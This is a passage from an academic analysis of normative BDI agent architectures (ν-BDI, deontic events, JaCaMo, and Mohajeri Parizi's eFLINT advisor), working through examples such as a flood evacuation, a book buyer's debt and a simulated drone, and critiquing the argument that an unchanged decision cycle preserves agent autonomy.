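Here base(*p*) is the value of the goals the instance achieves, *f* and *v* are the numbers of norms it fulfils and violates, and *w*<sub>f</sub> and *w*<sub>v</sub> are the weights for one fulfilment and one violation. The agent adopts an instance with the highest score, and the rest of the decision cycle is unchanged.

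### Six ways to evacuate a flooded area

In the paper's example, an agent assists an emergency team and knows of five numbered areas, of which only area 1 is high-risk. A report of medium flooding in area 1 triggers a plan with three steps: isolate area *X*, evacuate its people to area *Y*, and send emergency services from area *Z*. The plan's context condition requires *X* to be high-risk, *Y* and *Z* not to be, and *Y* to have a lower number than *Z*. With *X* = 1, six instances of the plan are possible.

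The agent is obliged to send help from a nearby area and forbidden to evacuate people to an unsafe area. At first it may evacuate people to any destination. Isolating an area makes the area with the next number unsafe, so once the agent isolates area 1, the norms forbid evacuation to area 2 but still allow it to areas 3 and 4. When help arrives, area 2 becomes safe again and both specific norms expire. The example sets the base utility of every instance to 0 and both weights to 1.

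| Evacuate to *Y* | Send help from *Z* | Prohibition on unsafe destinations | Obligation to send help from nearby | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | Violated | Violated | −2 |
| 3 | 4 | Fulfilled | Fulfilled | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |

If the agent suppresses the whole plan because some of its instances break the prohibition, none of the six remains available, and the people in area 1 stay where they are. The agent loses three instances that the prohibition allows, including the only one that satisfies both norms. If it blocks only the instances that break the prohibition, three remain, or one if it also requires the obligation to be met. ν-BDI ranks instances without blocking any, so all six stay available and it chooses the one with a score of 2.

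This comparison favours plan suppression because it assumes the agent knows that area 2 will become unsafe. When the flood report arrives, area 2 is still safe and no specific norm is in force. An agent that looked only at current norms would suppress no plans and could choose any of the six.

The scores don't reflect whether the rescue would succeed, because the example gives every instance the same base utility. The agent knows of only one emergency worker, who is in area 3, but the winning instance sends help from area 4. A base utility that reflected the chance of success would lower that instance's score.

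If area 4 is also high-risk, the context condition allows only three instances: evacuating to 2 with help from 3, to 2 with help from 5, and to 3 with help from 5. Each breaks at least one norm, so a strictly compliant agent would do nothing. ν-BDI scores them 0, −2 and 0. It rules out the instance with two violations, in line with its aim of allowing violations in a controlled, incremental way. But it gives the same score to moving people into an unsafe area and calling a crew from one area too far away, because the simple formula treats all violations as equally serious. A designer could avoid this by giving each norm its own weight.

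The agent may also violate a norm when it has a compliant alternative. In the original example, if evacuating to area 2 with help from area 3 were much faster, adding 3 to its base utility, its score would rise to 3 and the agent would choose it over the compliant instance, which scores 2. If the designer then raised the weight of a violation from 1 to 3, the fast instance would drop to 1 and the agent would comply.

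### What the authors proved and tested

Meneguzzi and colleagues prove three propositions about the 2015 version. First, when an agent executes an action as part of a plan, the resulting changes to its beliefs contain no unfilled variables, so the simulation always produces definite facts that the agent can check against its norms. Second, if an agent fulfils an obligation within a sequence of belief states, the obligation remains fulfilled in any longer sequence that contains it. Third, the same holds for a violated prohibition. The agent can therefore record the fulfilment or violation once and stop checking. Meneguzzi and colleagues also argue that plan selection always terminates, since it loops over finite sets.

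These results support the bookkeeping, but they do not establish that ν-BDI restricts an agent no more than its norms require. The argument for that claim relies on the design and on examples such as the flood, and the paper contains no theorem about autonomy.

The experimental evidence is thin. The 2015 paper promises an empirical evaluation and concludes that the computational overhead of reasoning about norms stays within reasonable bounds, but the accepted manuscript describes no experimental design, reports no measurements, and leaves a detailed complexity analysis to future work.

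Four of the same researchers had tested a forerunner of the system in *Acting on Norm Constrained Plans* (Oren, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2011). They placed a single agent in a grid of tiles, some of which held moderately or very dangerous bombs. The agent's one plan was to scan its surroundings, move, and then pick up a bomb, explode one or do nothing. Ten normative rules created and removed its norms. The agent gained 10 for exploding a bomb and 5 for picking one up. It lost 100 for an explosion too close to itself and 1 for stepping onto a dangerous bomb.

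Oren and colleagues compared this agent with one that always complied. When dangerous bombs surrounded the compliant agent, it stayed where it was, because every move would break a norm. The agent that could violate norms stepped onto one of the dangerous tiles and exploded the bomb on the opposite side from two tiles away, losing 1 but gaining 10. The two agents behaved differently only in this situation and in similar ones at the edges and corners of the grid. Across randomly generated worlds, the ability to violate norms improved results only slightly, though the paper gives no figure.

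Both agents took about 13 seconds to choose an action on a 2.4 GHz computer, because the program evaluated every possible way of carrying out the plan. The search takes exponential time in the worst case, but the agent can stop early and use the best answer it has found. The results show that an agent can gain from breaking a minor norm to keep a more important one. They can't be used to judge ν-BDI's performance, because the 2011 system used a different algorithm and a weaker kind of obligation, which governs how an agent performs an action but never requires it to act.

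### What the agent must know in advance

ν-BDI assumes that the agent knows the preconditions and effects of every action in its plans, and that every action succeeds. Meneguzzi and colleagues justify the second assumption by pointing out that existing BDI architectures have no probabilistic model of failure. In a flood, it is a strong assumption. If water blocks the road, the crew does not arrive and area 2 remains unsafe, although the agent chose its plan on the basis that both norms would expire. When an action has an effect the agent didn't foresee, any resulting breach is a violation unawares, and no weighting of violations could have prevented it.

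The simulation also assumes that the agent executes its plans one after another. If it pursues two plans at once, one can change the facts on which the other's score depends. Each norm can concern only a single action or belief, and the 2015 version leaves out permissions.

Finally, the agent needs numerical values for its goals and for fulfilling and violating norms. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents*, among others, makes a similar assumption, comparing plans by the utility gained from goals and lost through violations. Meneguzzi and colleagues explain how the agent combines these values but not how a designer should choose them. If a programmer guesses them, the resulting ranking of plans is no better founded than the order of plans in a file, though it is easier to adjust.

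### Whether choosing by utility is enough

Unlike the coin-flipping buyer, a ν-BDI agent can change its choice when a goal becomes more valuable or a violation has worse consequences. It also knows which norms a plan would violate before committing to it, so it can violate norms knowingly. This is an advance on an agent whose forbidden plans have been removed.

But the same mechanism can produce an agent that never violates a norm when it can foresee the violation. Meneguzzi and colleagues point out that a designer can force full compliance by setting the base utilities and the weight of fulfilment to 0. Every instance with a violation then scores below zero, and the agent can discard it. This is regimentation inside the agent, and they acknowledge that it removes the ability to override norms. A very high weight on violations has much the same effect if a compliant option exists. The agent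 then resembles the buyer whose duties outweigh every goal. Choosing by utility therefore gives an agent norm autonomy over compliance only if the weights leave some realistic situation in which it would decide differently.

Those weights are the designer's unless the agent can form or revise them. In López y López's model, the importance of a goal changes with the agent's motivations. ν-BDI can store such values in its base utility, but nothing in the architecture generates them. A designer could connect the two models so that the agent weighs its norms against goals that arise from its own motivations.

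The agent also has little control over which norms it holds. Specific norms come and go as its beliefs change, but the 2015 algorithms do not change the set of abstract norms, although the 2015 paper says that an extension could allow this. Meneguzzi and Luck's 2009 agent can ignore a norm when it first learns of it. The 2015 agent is freer than the 2009 agent to break its norms but less free to refuse them.

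## Following and violating an obligation as plans

ν-BDI simulates every available plan instance and counts the norms it would break. A simpler approach relies on the agent's ordinary way of choosing plans. An obligation reaches the agent as an event, much as a perceived poster does, and the agent's plans for that event determine what happens next. One plan may fulfil the obligation and another may break it.

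### Obligations as events

In *Towards socially sophisticated BDI agents* (2000), Dignum, Morley and colleagues proposed an agent that works this way. They rejected two easier designs. The first builds norms into the agent's code, so the agent cannot adapt when it meets agents that follow different norms. The second uses norms to filter the agent's goals, so the agent obeys whenever it can, but they wanted the agent to have a motive for deciding to obey.

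They use "norm" more narrowly than most authors, for a standard that people follow because it benefits their group. For example, employees follow a norm if they all start at nine because this makes meetings easier to plan. If the firm cuts the pay of anyone who is late more than three times, starting at nine is an obligation, which carries a specified punishment. The agent stores both kinds of rule explicitly, and both can produce events.

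Suppose an agent called Al must do task *p* for Bob whenever condition *c* holds. Al stores this as a conditional obligation:

O<sub>Al,Bob</sub>(*p* | *c*)

When Al comes to believe *c*, the event O<sub>Al,Bob</sub>(*p*) joins the queue of events waiting for a response. Dignum and colleagues call this a deontic event, which signals to the agent that an obligation or norm now applies. Al then looks for plans triggered by it, as it would for any other event.

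An agent that wants to meet its obligation to achieve *p* can have a plan whose body is the goal of achieving *p*. An unscrupulous agent that finds the obligation burdensome might instead have a plan to leave the country. Both plans respond to the same event, and the interpreter, the program that runs the decision cycle, has no rule that favours the first. The agent that leaves has still taken full account of its obligation, because the obligation triggered its plan to leave.

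Dignum and colleagues list other reasons why an agent might not follow a norm or obligation. The norm's condition may not hold, the agent may not have adopted the norm, or following it may make matters worse. The norm may also conflict with another norm or with something the agent already intends. For example, a member of a university department should attend the weekly seminar but has an obligation to telephone somebody at the same time. The 2000 paper concentrates on conflicts and leaves aside adoption and counterproductive norms.

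### Looking ahead to further obligations

Dignum and colleagues changed the decision cycle because of conflicts. In their example, a norm requires Al to tell Bob if it does not intend to do the task, so the norm does not apply until Al has decided against the task. With an ordinary decision cycle, Al would drop the task in one turn and discover in the next that it has to tell Bob. If Al can't reach Bob, it must either accept a reputation for unreliability or try to undo its decision. The task may have been trivial, so Al would have done better to consider the duty before deciding.

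The modified cycle therefore has an additional step. In outline, it runs as follows:

```
repeat
    choose events from the queue
    add the deontic events that could follow from the choice    (new)
    list the sets of plans the agent could adopt together       (previously single plans)
    choose one of these sets
    update the intentions and execute
    collect new events from outside
    drop whatever is achieved or has become impossible
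```

Dignum and colleagues call the added events potential deontic events, because they occur only if the agent makes certain choices. Suppose Al owes one task to Bob, its boss, and another to Chris, a co-worker. The obligations come into force at once, and Al can't fulfil both. Without the norm about telling people, Al has three options: Bob's task, Chris's task or neither. With the norm, it has eight. It can do Bob's task and either tell Chris or not, do Chris's task and either tell Bob or not, or do neither task and tell both of them, only Bob, only Chris or nobody. If Al ranks its obligation to Bob above its obligation to Chris, and nothing else matters, it does Bob's task and tells Chris.

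Al can thus see the consequences of breaking an obligation before it commits itself, but the method gives it a longer list of options. With five tasks of which Al could do only one, it would produce 112 options. Dignum and colleagues outline the cycle and report no running program. They also assume that the agent's norms are fixed in advance.

### Obligations in JaCaMo

JaCaMo, a platform for programming groups of agents, their environment and their organisation, also delivers obligations as events. According to the documentation for MOISE, JaCaMo's organisational part, an agent with an active obligation receives a belief that names the agent, the norm, the goal and the deadline. The agent also receives a signal when the obligation is fulfilled, unfulfilled or no longer active.

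In one example from the documentation, three agents write a paper together. One of them, Carol, has two plans for responding to an obligation to take on a mission, which is a set of goals within the joint project. The first plan accepts the collaborator's mission, and the second prints a message that she is ignoring the obligation. The second plan matches any mission, including the collaborator's, so by default Carol accepts that mission only because the accepting plan comes first in her program.

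Programmers who want obedient agents do not have to write such plans themselves. *Dimensions in programming multi-agent systems*, by Boissier, Bordini and colleagues, describes a library with a plan that gives the agent goal *g* whenever the organisation obliges it to achieve *g*. The library is optional because in some applications agents should decide for their own reasons whether to adopt the goal. Agents in JaCaMo can still violate obligations. If an agent misses a deadline, the platform notifies the others working on the same project, and one of them may blacklist it.

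### The norm reasoner

In JaCaMo, the organisation works out who has which obligations. Mohajeri Parizi gives this job to a normative advisor, a separate agent that runs a norm reasoner and reports its conclusions to the agent that consults it. An agent can have its own advisor or share one, and it can have several for different sets of norms.

The norm reasoner is eFLINT, a language and interpreter for norms from laws, contracts and organisational policies. It draws on the jurist Wesley Hohfeld's analysis, in which legal relations come in pairs. For example, a buyer's duty to pay is paired with the seller's claim to be paid, and a seller's power to change the buyer's legal position is paired with the buyer's liability to that change.

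An eFLINT specification declares types of facts, acts, duties and events, and states what each act creates or ends. The specification for the sale contains four acts:

| Act | Who performs it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | Seller | The buyer can accept |
| Accept | Buyer | The buyer can pay and has a duty to do so; the seller can deliver and has a duty to do so |
| Pay | Buyer | The duty to pay ends |
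| Deliver | Seller | The duty to deliver ends |

The reasoner holds a set of facts, called the normative state, that includes the current duties and powers. When somebody reports an act, the reasoner applies the act's effects and returns what has changed. It also accepts questions, such as whether a duty has been violated. Because it accepts new or extended rules too, a designer can, for example, add a payment deadline while the system is running.

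The reasoner does not prevent anyone from breaking a rule. If it receives an act whose preconditions do not hold, such as accepting an offer that nobody made, it still applies the act's effects but reports a violation. The basic advisor that Mohajeri Parizi publishes, however, submits only acts that the reasoner currently allows, and answers any other report with a message that the act failed, so accepting a non-existent offer creates no debt. If the advisor passed on every act, the same acceptance would create a debt and a violation.

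eFLINT can report a missed deadline late, because it generally sends out information only in response to a request. If the buyer's week runs out at midnight and nobody contacts the reasoner until morning, it won't report the violation until then. Where this delay matters, Mohajeri Parizi suggests having a clock send the reasoner regular events.

### The advisor and the agent that consults it

The advisor is also a BDI agent, but it has a norm reasoner instead of a belief base. Like the buyer, it takes events, finds plans for them and tests the plans' context conditions, but its conditions concern the normative state, for example whether the buyer is currently able to accept an offer.

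An ordinary belief base in the style of the logic language Prolog derives a conclusion when the agent asks for it, while eFLINT also derives conclusions whenever its information changes. The advisor therefore receives events about new and ended duties, powers gained or lost, and violations without having to ask. The basic advisor has plans that pass new duties on to its parent, the agent that created it, and withdraw them when they end. Other plans answer questions about what is permitted and handle reports of acts.

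As a result, the parent learns of obligations and prohibitions in different ways. The basic advisor tells the parent about a new duty without being asked, but says whether an act is permitted only when asked. A parent that never asks may learn that it lacked permission only when it reports the act and the advisor replies that it failed. Mohajeri Parizi notes that a fuller advisor could also report violations and changes in what the parent may do.

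In the sale, information passes between the buyer, the advisor and the reasoner as follows:

1. The buyer reports the seller's offer to its advisor, decides to buy, and sends an acceptance to the seller.
2. The seller acknowledges the acceptance. Only then does the buyer report to its advisor that it has accepted.
3. The advisor checks that acceptance is currently possible and submits it to eFLINT.
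4. eFLINT creates the duties to pay and to deliver, and the advisor receives an event for each.
5. The advisor tells the buyer about both duties. Each message adds a belief to the buyer's belief base and so creates an event.
6. In response to the seller's duty, the buyer records that it expects a delivery. In response to its own duty, it adopts the goal of paying.
7. The buyer pays and reports this to its advisor. eFLINT ends the duty, and the advisor withdraws the corresponding belief.

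In the second step, the buyer's program determines what counts as an acceptance. Mohajeri Parizi calls this qualification, which means treating an event as an act with a meaning under the norms. Qualification can also take place in the norms themselves. For instance, an eFLINT rule can count a completed bank transfer from buyer to seller as payment, so an agent only has to report the transfer.

The advisor depends on these reports. If the buyer pays but does not report it, its advisor still treats the duty as active. If the buyer falsely reports a payment, its advisor ends the duty. A seller with a separate advisor would still have a record of the debt. The architecture therefore guarantees only that an agent's normative conclusions follow from the norms and the reports, not that they are correct.

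Unlike Dignum and colleagues, Mohajeri Parizi leaves the consulting agent's decision cycle unchanged, and he takes this as a reason to think that norms do not reduce its autonomy. But the buyer has no built-in way to choose among sets of plans as Al does. If it has 5 and learns of two debts of 5, each notice separately leads it to adopt a goal of paying. It can pay only one debt, and nothing in the cycle makes it compare the two first.

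A programmer could add some foresight because the reasoner's state can be reversed. The buyer could have its advisor apply an act hypothetically, check which duties would result, and then undo it. This would help with duties that follow from acts, but Al's duty to tell Bob follows from an intention, so the reasoner would also need a fact that represents what Al intends.

### Why the norms stay outside the agent

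Earlier designs mostly put norms inside the agent. Some store norms as facts and let the agent's existing inference engine reason about them. Others add obligations to the decision cycle as a separate component. Mohajeri Parizi observes that both treat the agent as one program with one sequence of operations, which he considers unnecessary. An agent can instead consist of several programs that run at the same time and exchange messages.

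He gives three reasons for placing norms in a separate program. First, norms come from several sources and may have several conflicting interpretations. If each set of norms has its own advisor, the agent can add or drop an advisor, or change its priority, without rewriting the others. Second, researchers still disagree about how best to represent norms and resolve conflicts between them. If the reasoner is separate, a designer can replace eFLINT with another tool and compare the results. Third, most norms concern a whole social system, and only a few matter to a particular agent at a particular time. An advisor can process the rest elsewhere and report only the conclusions its parent needs.

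Mohajeri Parizi's model of a data market shows the practical benefit. David needs the result of an analysis. Bob has the data and Alice has the two algorithms, but they do not trust each other. Both trust Charlie, who runs the first algorithm on Bob's data and sends the output to Alice, who runs the second and sends the final result to David. All four participants use the same agent and advisor programs, and differ only in the eFLINT contract their advisor loads. Bob's contract gives him one duty, which is to send his data to Charlie. David has no duties under his contract, but it gives him the expectation that Alice will send the result.

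A designer can thus set up a new collaboration by writing new contracts, as long as the agents already have plans for the acts in those contracts, such as sending data. If a contract imposed a duty to insure the data, the advisor would derive that duty correctly, but an agent with no plan for insurance could not fulfil it.

Two of Mohajeri Parizi's collaborators had already argued for separate normative components. In *The Role of Normware in Trustworthy and Explainable AI*, Sileno, Boer and van Engers (2018) use "normware" to mean both computational artefacts that specify norms and a collection of such components that guides a system's behaviour but cannot control it. They imagine a planning program that is asked to catch as many fish as possible with little effort and proposes fishing with bombs. A separate component predicts the damage to future fish stocks and sends the plan back for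 revision. An advisor has less influence than this component because it reports duties and permissions but does not send plans back.

*Deontic Sensors* (2018) also puts normative reasoning outside the agent. It argues that existing platforms either lack normative reasoning or build it in so tightly that other programs cannot use it, and it therefore offers this reasoning as a resource within an open system of agents. The case for separating normative reasoning from the agent therefore doesn't depend on eFLINT or on Mohajeri Parizi's platform.

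### The buyer's plans for its debt

Once the advisor has reported the duty to pay, the outcome depends on the buyer's plans. Mohajeri Parizi publishes the following two, given here in plain words:

```
COMPLY
    event:      new belief duty_to_pay(Buyer, Seller, Price)
    condition:  my advisor sent it, and I am Buyer
    steps:      adopt the goal pay(Seller, Price)

PAY
    event:      new goal pay(Seller, Price)
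    condition:  I have at least Price
    steps:      transfer Price to Seller
                report the payment to my advisor
```

The condition of COMPLY makes the buyer respond only to notices from its advisor, so a seller could not trigger the plan by announcing that the buyer owed money. COMPLY also separates the decision to pay from the means of payment. The buyer adopts an explicit goal to pay, which lets it use any plan it has for paying, and a reader of its program can see why it transferred the money.

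The published program contains a second plan for the goal of paying, meant for a buyer who is short of money, but its steps are left unwritten. There is no published plan for violating the duty. Such plans are easy to add, however. The next three are hypothetical and do not come from the thesis:

```
IGNORE
    event:      new belief duty_to_pay(Buyer, Seller, Price)
    condition:  my advisor sent it, and I am Buyer
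    steps:      none

REFUSE
    event:      new belief duty_to_pay(Buyer, Seller, Price)
    condition:  my advisor sent it, I am Buyer, and I want an item
                that I can afford now but not after paying Price
    steps:      record that I have refused to pay Seller
                buy the item

BORROW
    event:      new goal pay(Seller, Price)
    condition:  I have less than Price, and a friend will lend me the rest
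    steps:      borrow the rest
                adopt the goal pay(Seller, Price) again
```

IGNORE and REFUSE both leave the seller unpaid, but IGNORE discards every notice of a debt, regardless of the amount or what else the buyer wants. REFUSE applies only if paying the debt would prevent the buyer from getting something it wants. A buyer that runs REFUSE has therefore compared the debt with its money and its wishes, which makes this a simple case of knowing violation. A plan for evasion would have the same trigger, and its only step would be to leave the market.

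BORROW responds to the goal of paying, so the buyer considers it only after COMPLY has run. A buyer that borrows has already decided to pay and is looking for a way to do it.

### Two sets of beliefs and two orders of plans

Suppose the buyer has the plans REFUSE, COMPLY, PAY and BORROW, in that order, runs the first applicable one for each event, and updates its belief about its money after every transaction. Its advisor reports a debt of 5.

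In one situation, the buyer again has 10 and wants the concert ticket, which costs 8. It could not afford the ticket if it paid the seller. REFUSE and COMPLY are both applicable, but REFUSE comes first, so the buyer records its refusal and buys the ticket. It has 2 left and still owes 5.

In another situation, the buyer spent 8 on something else while it waited for the seller's acknowledgement. It has 2 left, wants nothing more, and has a friend who will lend it money. REFUSE is not applicable, so the buyer runs COMPLY and adopts the goal of paying 5. PAY is not applicable either, because the buyer is 3 short. It runs BORROW, which brings its money to 5 and adopts the goal again. PAY is now applicable, so the buyer transfers the money and reports the payment, and the duty ends.

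Now suppose the programmer swaps REFUSE and COMPLY and changes nothing else:

| Buyer's beliefs | REFUSE before COMPLY | COMPLY before REFUSE |
|---|---|---|
| Has 10, wants a ticket for 8 | REFUSE: buys the ticket and still owes 5 | COMPLY, PAY: pays the debt and cannot afford the ticket |
| Has 2, wants nothing else, can borrow 3 | COMPLY, BORROW, PAY: pays the debt and owes a friend 3 | COMPLY, BORROW, PAY: the same |

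The swap turns a buyer that breaks its obligation into one that keeps it, although its beliefs, its wishes and the norms stay the same. The swap has no effect in the second situation, because only one of the two plans is applicable there. A tester who tried only a buyer without competing wishes would not notice that the programs differed.

The position of IGNORE matters even more, because it has the same event and condition as COMPLY. IGNORE never runs if the programmer puts it below COMPLY, but if it is at the top, it always runs first and the buyer never pays or refuses any debt.

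If REFUSE comes first, the buyer also refuses to pay whenever paying would leave it unable to afford something it wants, even if it wants it only slightly, whereas if COMPLY comes first, it tries to pay no matter how much it wants the ticket. A programmer can refine the conditions, for example by applying REFUSE only to items above a certain importance, but must then decide in advance which wishes outweigh which debts.

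The buyer also makes this choice only once, when the notice arrives. If the concert is cancelled and the buyer gets its 8 back, it can easily pay the seller. But it has already responded to the notice, so it will not reconsider the debt unless a new event, such as a reminder or the refund itself, triggers a plan to do so.

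## The argument that an unchanged decision cycle preserves autonomy

With the plans REFUSE and COMPLY, a buyer decides whether to pay a debt in the same way as it decides anything else, by selecting a plan for an event. Mohajeri Parizi bases his claim about autonomy on this. He first published the argument in 2022 with three colleagues, and it takes up only a few sentences of the thesis. It has three stated premises and an unstated one, which comes last here:

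1. An agent's autonomy towards norms lies in its ability to process or ignore what the norm reasoner reports, and to follow or violate its conclusions.
2. The agent does all of these things through plans in its own program.
3. Adding a normative advisor changes neither the agent's programming language nor its decision cycle.
4. If an addition changes neither of these, the agent has no less autonomy than the same agent without norms.

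He writes that "intuitively, autonomy of the agents is also not demoted by integration of norms". Elsewhere in the thesis he makes the stronger claim that an agent can keep its autonomy whatever sources of norms it has adopted. He gives no measure of autonomy. He timed his platform, ASC2, against three other agent frameworks on three benchmarks, but ran no experiment comparing how much an agent can decide with and without an advisor.

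### Which abilities count as autonomy

Mohajeri Parizi lists six abilities of an agent with an advisor. It can (1) adopt and drop sets of norms, (2) interpret events in terms of the norms, (3) query or revise the normative state, (4) process or ignore normative events, (5) follow or violate normative conclusions, and (6) change how it does any of this while running. He connects only the fourth and fifth abilities to autonomy, although norm autonomy also covers the choice of which norms to adopt.

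The published buyer makes no such choice. Its initial goal is to create an advisor loaded with the norms of sale, and the plan for this goal has no context condition, so the buyer adopts the norms every time it starts. Mohajeri Parizi can answer that a designer could also program the choice to adopt norms. ASC2 agents have an action for dismissing an advisor, and he suggests that an agent could score how useful a set of norms has been and use the score to decide whether to keep them. This would give the buyer some control over adoption, but that control would extend only to its own records. If it dismisses its advisor while it owes 5, it stops receiving notices, but the seller's advisor still has a record of the debt.

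The premise also needs a stricter reading of "ability", because an agent can violate its duties without deciding anything about them, as the coin-flipping buyer does. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a 2026 paper that surveys normative agents, applies a more demanding test. It describes one earlier framework as restricting autonomy because its agents adapt to the norms they have accepted but have no process for accepting or rejecting norms.

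Mohajeri Parizi could accept such a test for compliance, since the definition he takes from Boella and colleagues already requires a decision. Accepting it would make the premise more plausible, but would also require more of the agent's plans.

### What the published agents can do

The claim that plans are enough for an agent to follow or violate norms is correct, as REFUSE and COMPLY show. But no buyer in the thesis has a plan like REFUSE, and the steps for a buyer short of money are also missing. The published buyer can therefore fail to pay because it is unable to, but it cannot refuse.

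The same is true of Mohajeri Parizi's data market. Each participant's only plan for its own duty is to send the data it owes. Mohajeri Parizi considers what would happen if Bob failed to send his data. Charlie would have nothing to compute with, Alice could not produce David's result, and David would have to work out whom to hold accountable. The question is useful to a market designer, but Bob's program gives him no way to decide to withhold the data.

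In the published sale example, the norm reasoner, eFLINT, cannot report a violation either, whatever the buyer does. The two duties have no violation condition, and the basic advisor does not pass forbidden acts to eFLINT.

The advisor's filter can also leave the buyer unaware of a debt. Suppose the market adds a rule that nobody with an unpaid debt may accept another offer. A buyer who already owes one seller accepts a second seller's offer anyway, the second seller acknowledges it, and the buyer reports the acceptance to its advisor. Under the norms this creates a second debt, but the basic advisor rejects the report, so the buyer has no record of the debt, although the seller may already have sent the book. The filter did not stop the buyer from breaking the rule, because the buyer had already sent its acceptance. But the buyer may now fail to pay the second seller because it doesn't know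 about the debt.

Mohajeri Parizi can fairly reply that these are gaps in an example, and that a programmer could fill them quickly by adding REFUSE to the buyer, giving the duty to pay a time limit, and removing one condition from the advisor's program. Other work with eFLINT supports him. *Managing Administrative Law Cases using an Adaptable Model-driven Norm-enforcing Tool* (2025) applies eFLINT to requests for relief from municipal taxes, and describes a reasoner that copes with non-compliant behaviour and shows violations to the user.

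The reply shows that the architecture can support agents that violate norms, but also that adding an advisor does not produce such an agent until somebody writes the plans. Some other designs do not depend on a programmer writing plans for violation. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) describes an approach in which a program works out the results of both compliance and violation whenever a norm is triggered, including their effects on other goals and norms, and compares them by utility. Violation is then always among the options, even if no programmer thought of it. Such methods can require much more computation, as with one planner in the same survey that checks the agent's normative position after every action.

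### The designer's part in the decision

Even if the buyer has both plans, its designer wrote them and chose their order. Mohajeri Parizi reports that researchers have treated plan selection as the main point of autonomous choice in BDI agents. By default, however, the order of the plans determines which one the agent selects. ASC2 agents are also deterministic unless a programmer adds random numbers, so a buyer that refuses to pay would refuse again given the same program, beliefs and events.

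Determinism is the weaker part of this objection. Norm autonomy depends on whether the buyer would have decided differently with other beliefs or goals, and a deterministic program can meet that condition. Adding randomness would not help. Mohajeri Parizi shows how to make a plan applicable only when a random number between 0 and 1 exceeds 0.5, but a buyer with this condition on COMPLY would decide by chance, as a coin-flipper does.

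He could also point out that ASC2 agents can change their own plans while running, so the designer's order need not be final. But the buyer would need a plan for making those changes, and the designer would have to write that plan too.

A better answer is that designers also write the plans of agents without norms. If a designer's authorship takes away autonomy, a buyer without norms already lacks it, and adding norms cannot reduce it. The argument is only that norms do not reduce autonomy, so it does not depend on any BDI agent being autonomous in a deeper sense.

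The purpose of the thesis strengthens this answer. Mohajeri Parizi builds agents mainly as models of people and organisations, so that policymakers can study how rules would work. He doubts that software has real agency. The designer of a simulated market should decide which buyers are honest, because the simulation may be meant to show what happens when a tenth of them are not. Here, preserving autonomy means that the designer can still represent every kind of buyer, including those who break the rules.

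### What an unchanged cycle guarantees

The advisor leaves the buyer's language and decision cycle unchanged. The special vocabulary for duties and permitted acts is part of the advisor's program, and the buyer receives the advisor's conclusions as ordinary messages. Since nearly every part of an ASC2 agent is programmable, including how it selects plans, the premise is best understood to mean that an advisor requires no change to the cycle.

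The advisor does change the buyer's beliefs, however. This is harmless if the buyer controls its advisor. But a shared advisor run by the market could report a debt that did not exist, and a buyer that trusted it would pay. The buyer's operational independence therefore depends partly on who controls the advisor, even though its decision cycle is the same in both cases.

The unstated premise is the weakest, and another example in the thesis counts against it. Mohajeri Parizi describes a simulated military drone that must attack an enemy data network. In each of four districts it has six options, each combining a target with a light or heavy missile. Its advisor applies three tests, based on international humanitarian law, that compare the military advantage of each attack with the harm to civilians. The context condition of the drone's attack plan requires that the option has passed all three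 tests. If none has, the drone's only other plan is to record that there is no viable target.

One option is lawful in districts A and C, two are lawful in district D, and none is lawful in district B, so the drone does not attack there. If several options are lawful, the drone chooses the one with the greatest military advantage. Without the legal condition, it would make the same comparison among all six options. In district C, it would then fire a heavy missile at a data centre where the enemy president is, with 150 expected civilian deaths. With the condition, it fires a light missile at a relay station, with two expected civilian deaths.

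The example is meant to restrict the drone, and few people would want it to have more freedom. But the example shows that an agent can consult an advisor, keep its language and cycle, and still be unable to violate a norm when its advisor judges correctly. The cycle determines how an agent selects among applicable plans, but not which plans it has or what makes them applicable.

Mohajeri Parizi could reply that the designer imposed this restriction, since the legal condition is in the drone's program and a different program could omit it. This is true, and it supports a weaker version of the premise, that an advisor never forces an agent to lose autonomy. If a designer gives any agent without norms an advisor but writes no plans for the advisor's messages, the messages add beliefs that appear in none of the agent's context conditions and create events for which it has no plans. The agent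 uses some processing time on them but otherwise behaves exactly as before.

An agent that acts on its advisor's conclusions may still lose some autonomy. The thesis makes the stronger claim that an agent can keep its autonomy whatever norms it adopts. This is true if it means that a designer can always write such an agent, but false if it means that every agent with an advisor is as free as it was without one.

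The comparison with "the same agent without norms" is also less clear than it seems. The published buyer pays only when its advisor reports a duty. If a programmer removes the advisor and keeps the other plans, the buyer accepts a book and never pays for it. Without its advisor, the drone has no option marked as lawful, so it never attacks. Removing the norms gives the drone more options only if the programmer also removes the legal condition.

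Changing the decision cycle need not reduce autonomy. The step that Dignum and colleagues added gives Al more information before it decides. According to *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024), N-Jason schedules an agent's intentions by deadline and priority so that the agent can comply with norms as it runs. Helping an agent pay on time once it has decided to pay does not make it less autonomous.

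Mohajeri Parizi has a particular reason to accept this point. He recommends that future agents use declared preferences, which would be easier to inspect than plan order, to choose between following and violating norms. His method for handling preferences adds an operator to the programming language and a step to the decision cycle. If autonomy depended on leaving both unchanged, his recommendation would put it at risk.

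### Warnings and bans

An added market authority can also affect the buyer without changing its program. Suppose the authority bans the buyer for refusing to pay. The buyer has the same language, cycle and plans as before, but its plan for buying the next book now fails because no seller in the market will deal with it. If autonomy includes having options, the ban has reduced the buyer's autonomy.

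The loss comes from the market, though, not the advisor, and a buyer without an advisor would receive the same ban. That buyer would also be less able to avoid the ban, because it would not know that it had a duty to pay. A buyer whose advisor reports debts and violations can consider the ban before refusing to pay, and can respond to a warning by paying. Where somebody enforces the norms, being able to reason about them may therefore give an agent more control over what happens to it. This is a better defence of advisors than the unchanged cycle, but it applies only to agents with suitable plans, and the published buyer has no plan for responding to a warning.

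How the authority enforces the norms also matters. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* finds that few architectures for normative agents deal explicitly with regulated enforcement. The n-BDI architecture includes an enforcement mechanism, but it always rewards compliance and punishes violation. If the authority warns the buyer first, the buyer can decide again, because the warning is a new event. By then the buyer may have more money, or may no longer want what it was saving for.

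### Four buyers compared

Suppose four buyers each have 10, owe 5 for a book, due within a week, and want a concert ticket that costs 8. The first buyer has no advisor and no plans for debts. The second has the published plans COMPLY and PAY. The third also has REFUSE, placed above COMPLY. The fourth is a hypothetical buyer that chooses by stated preferences, which take account of how much it wants the ticket and what will happen if it does not pay.

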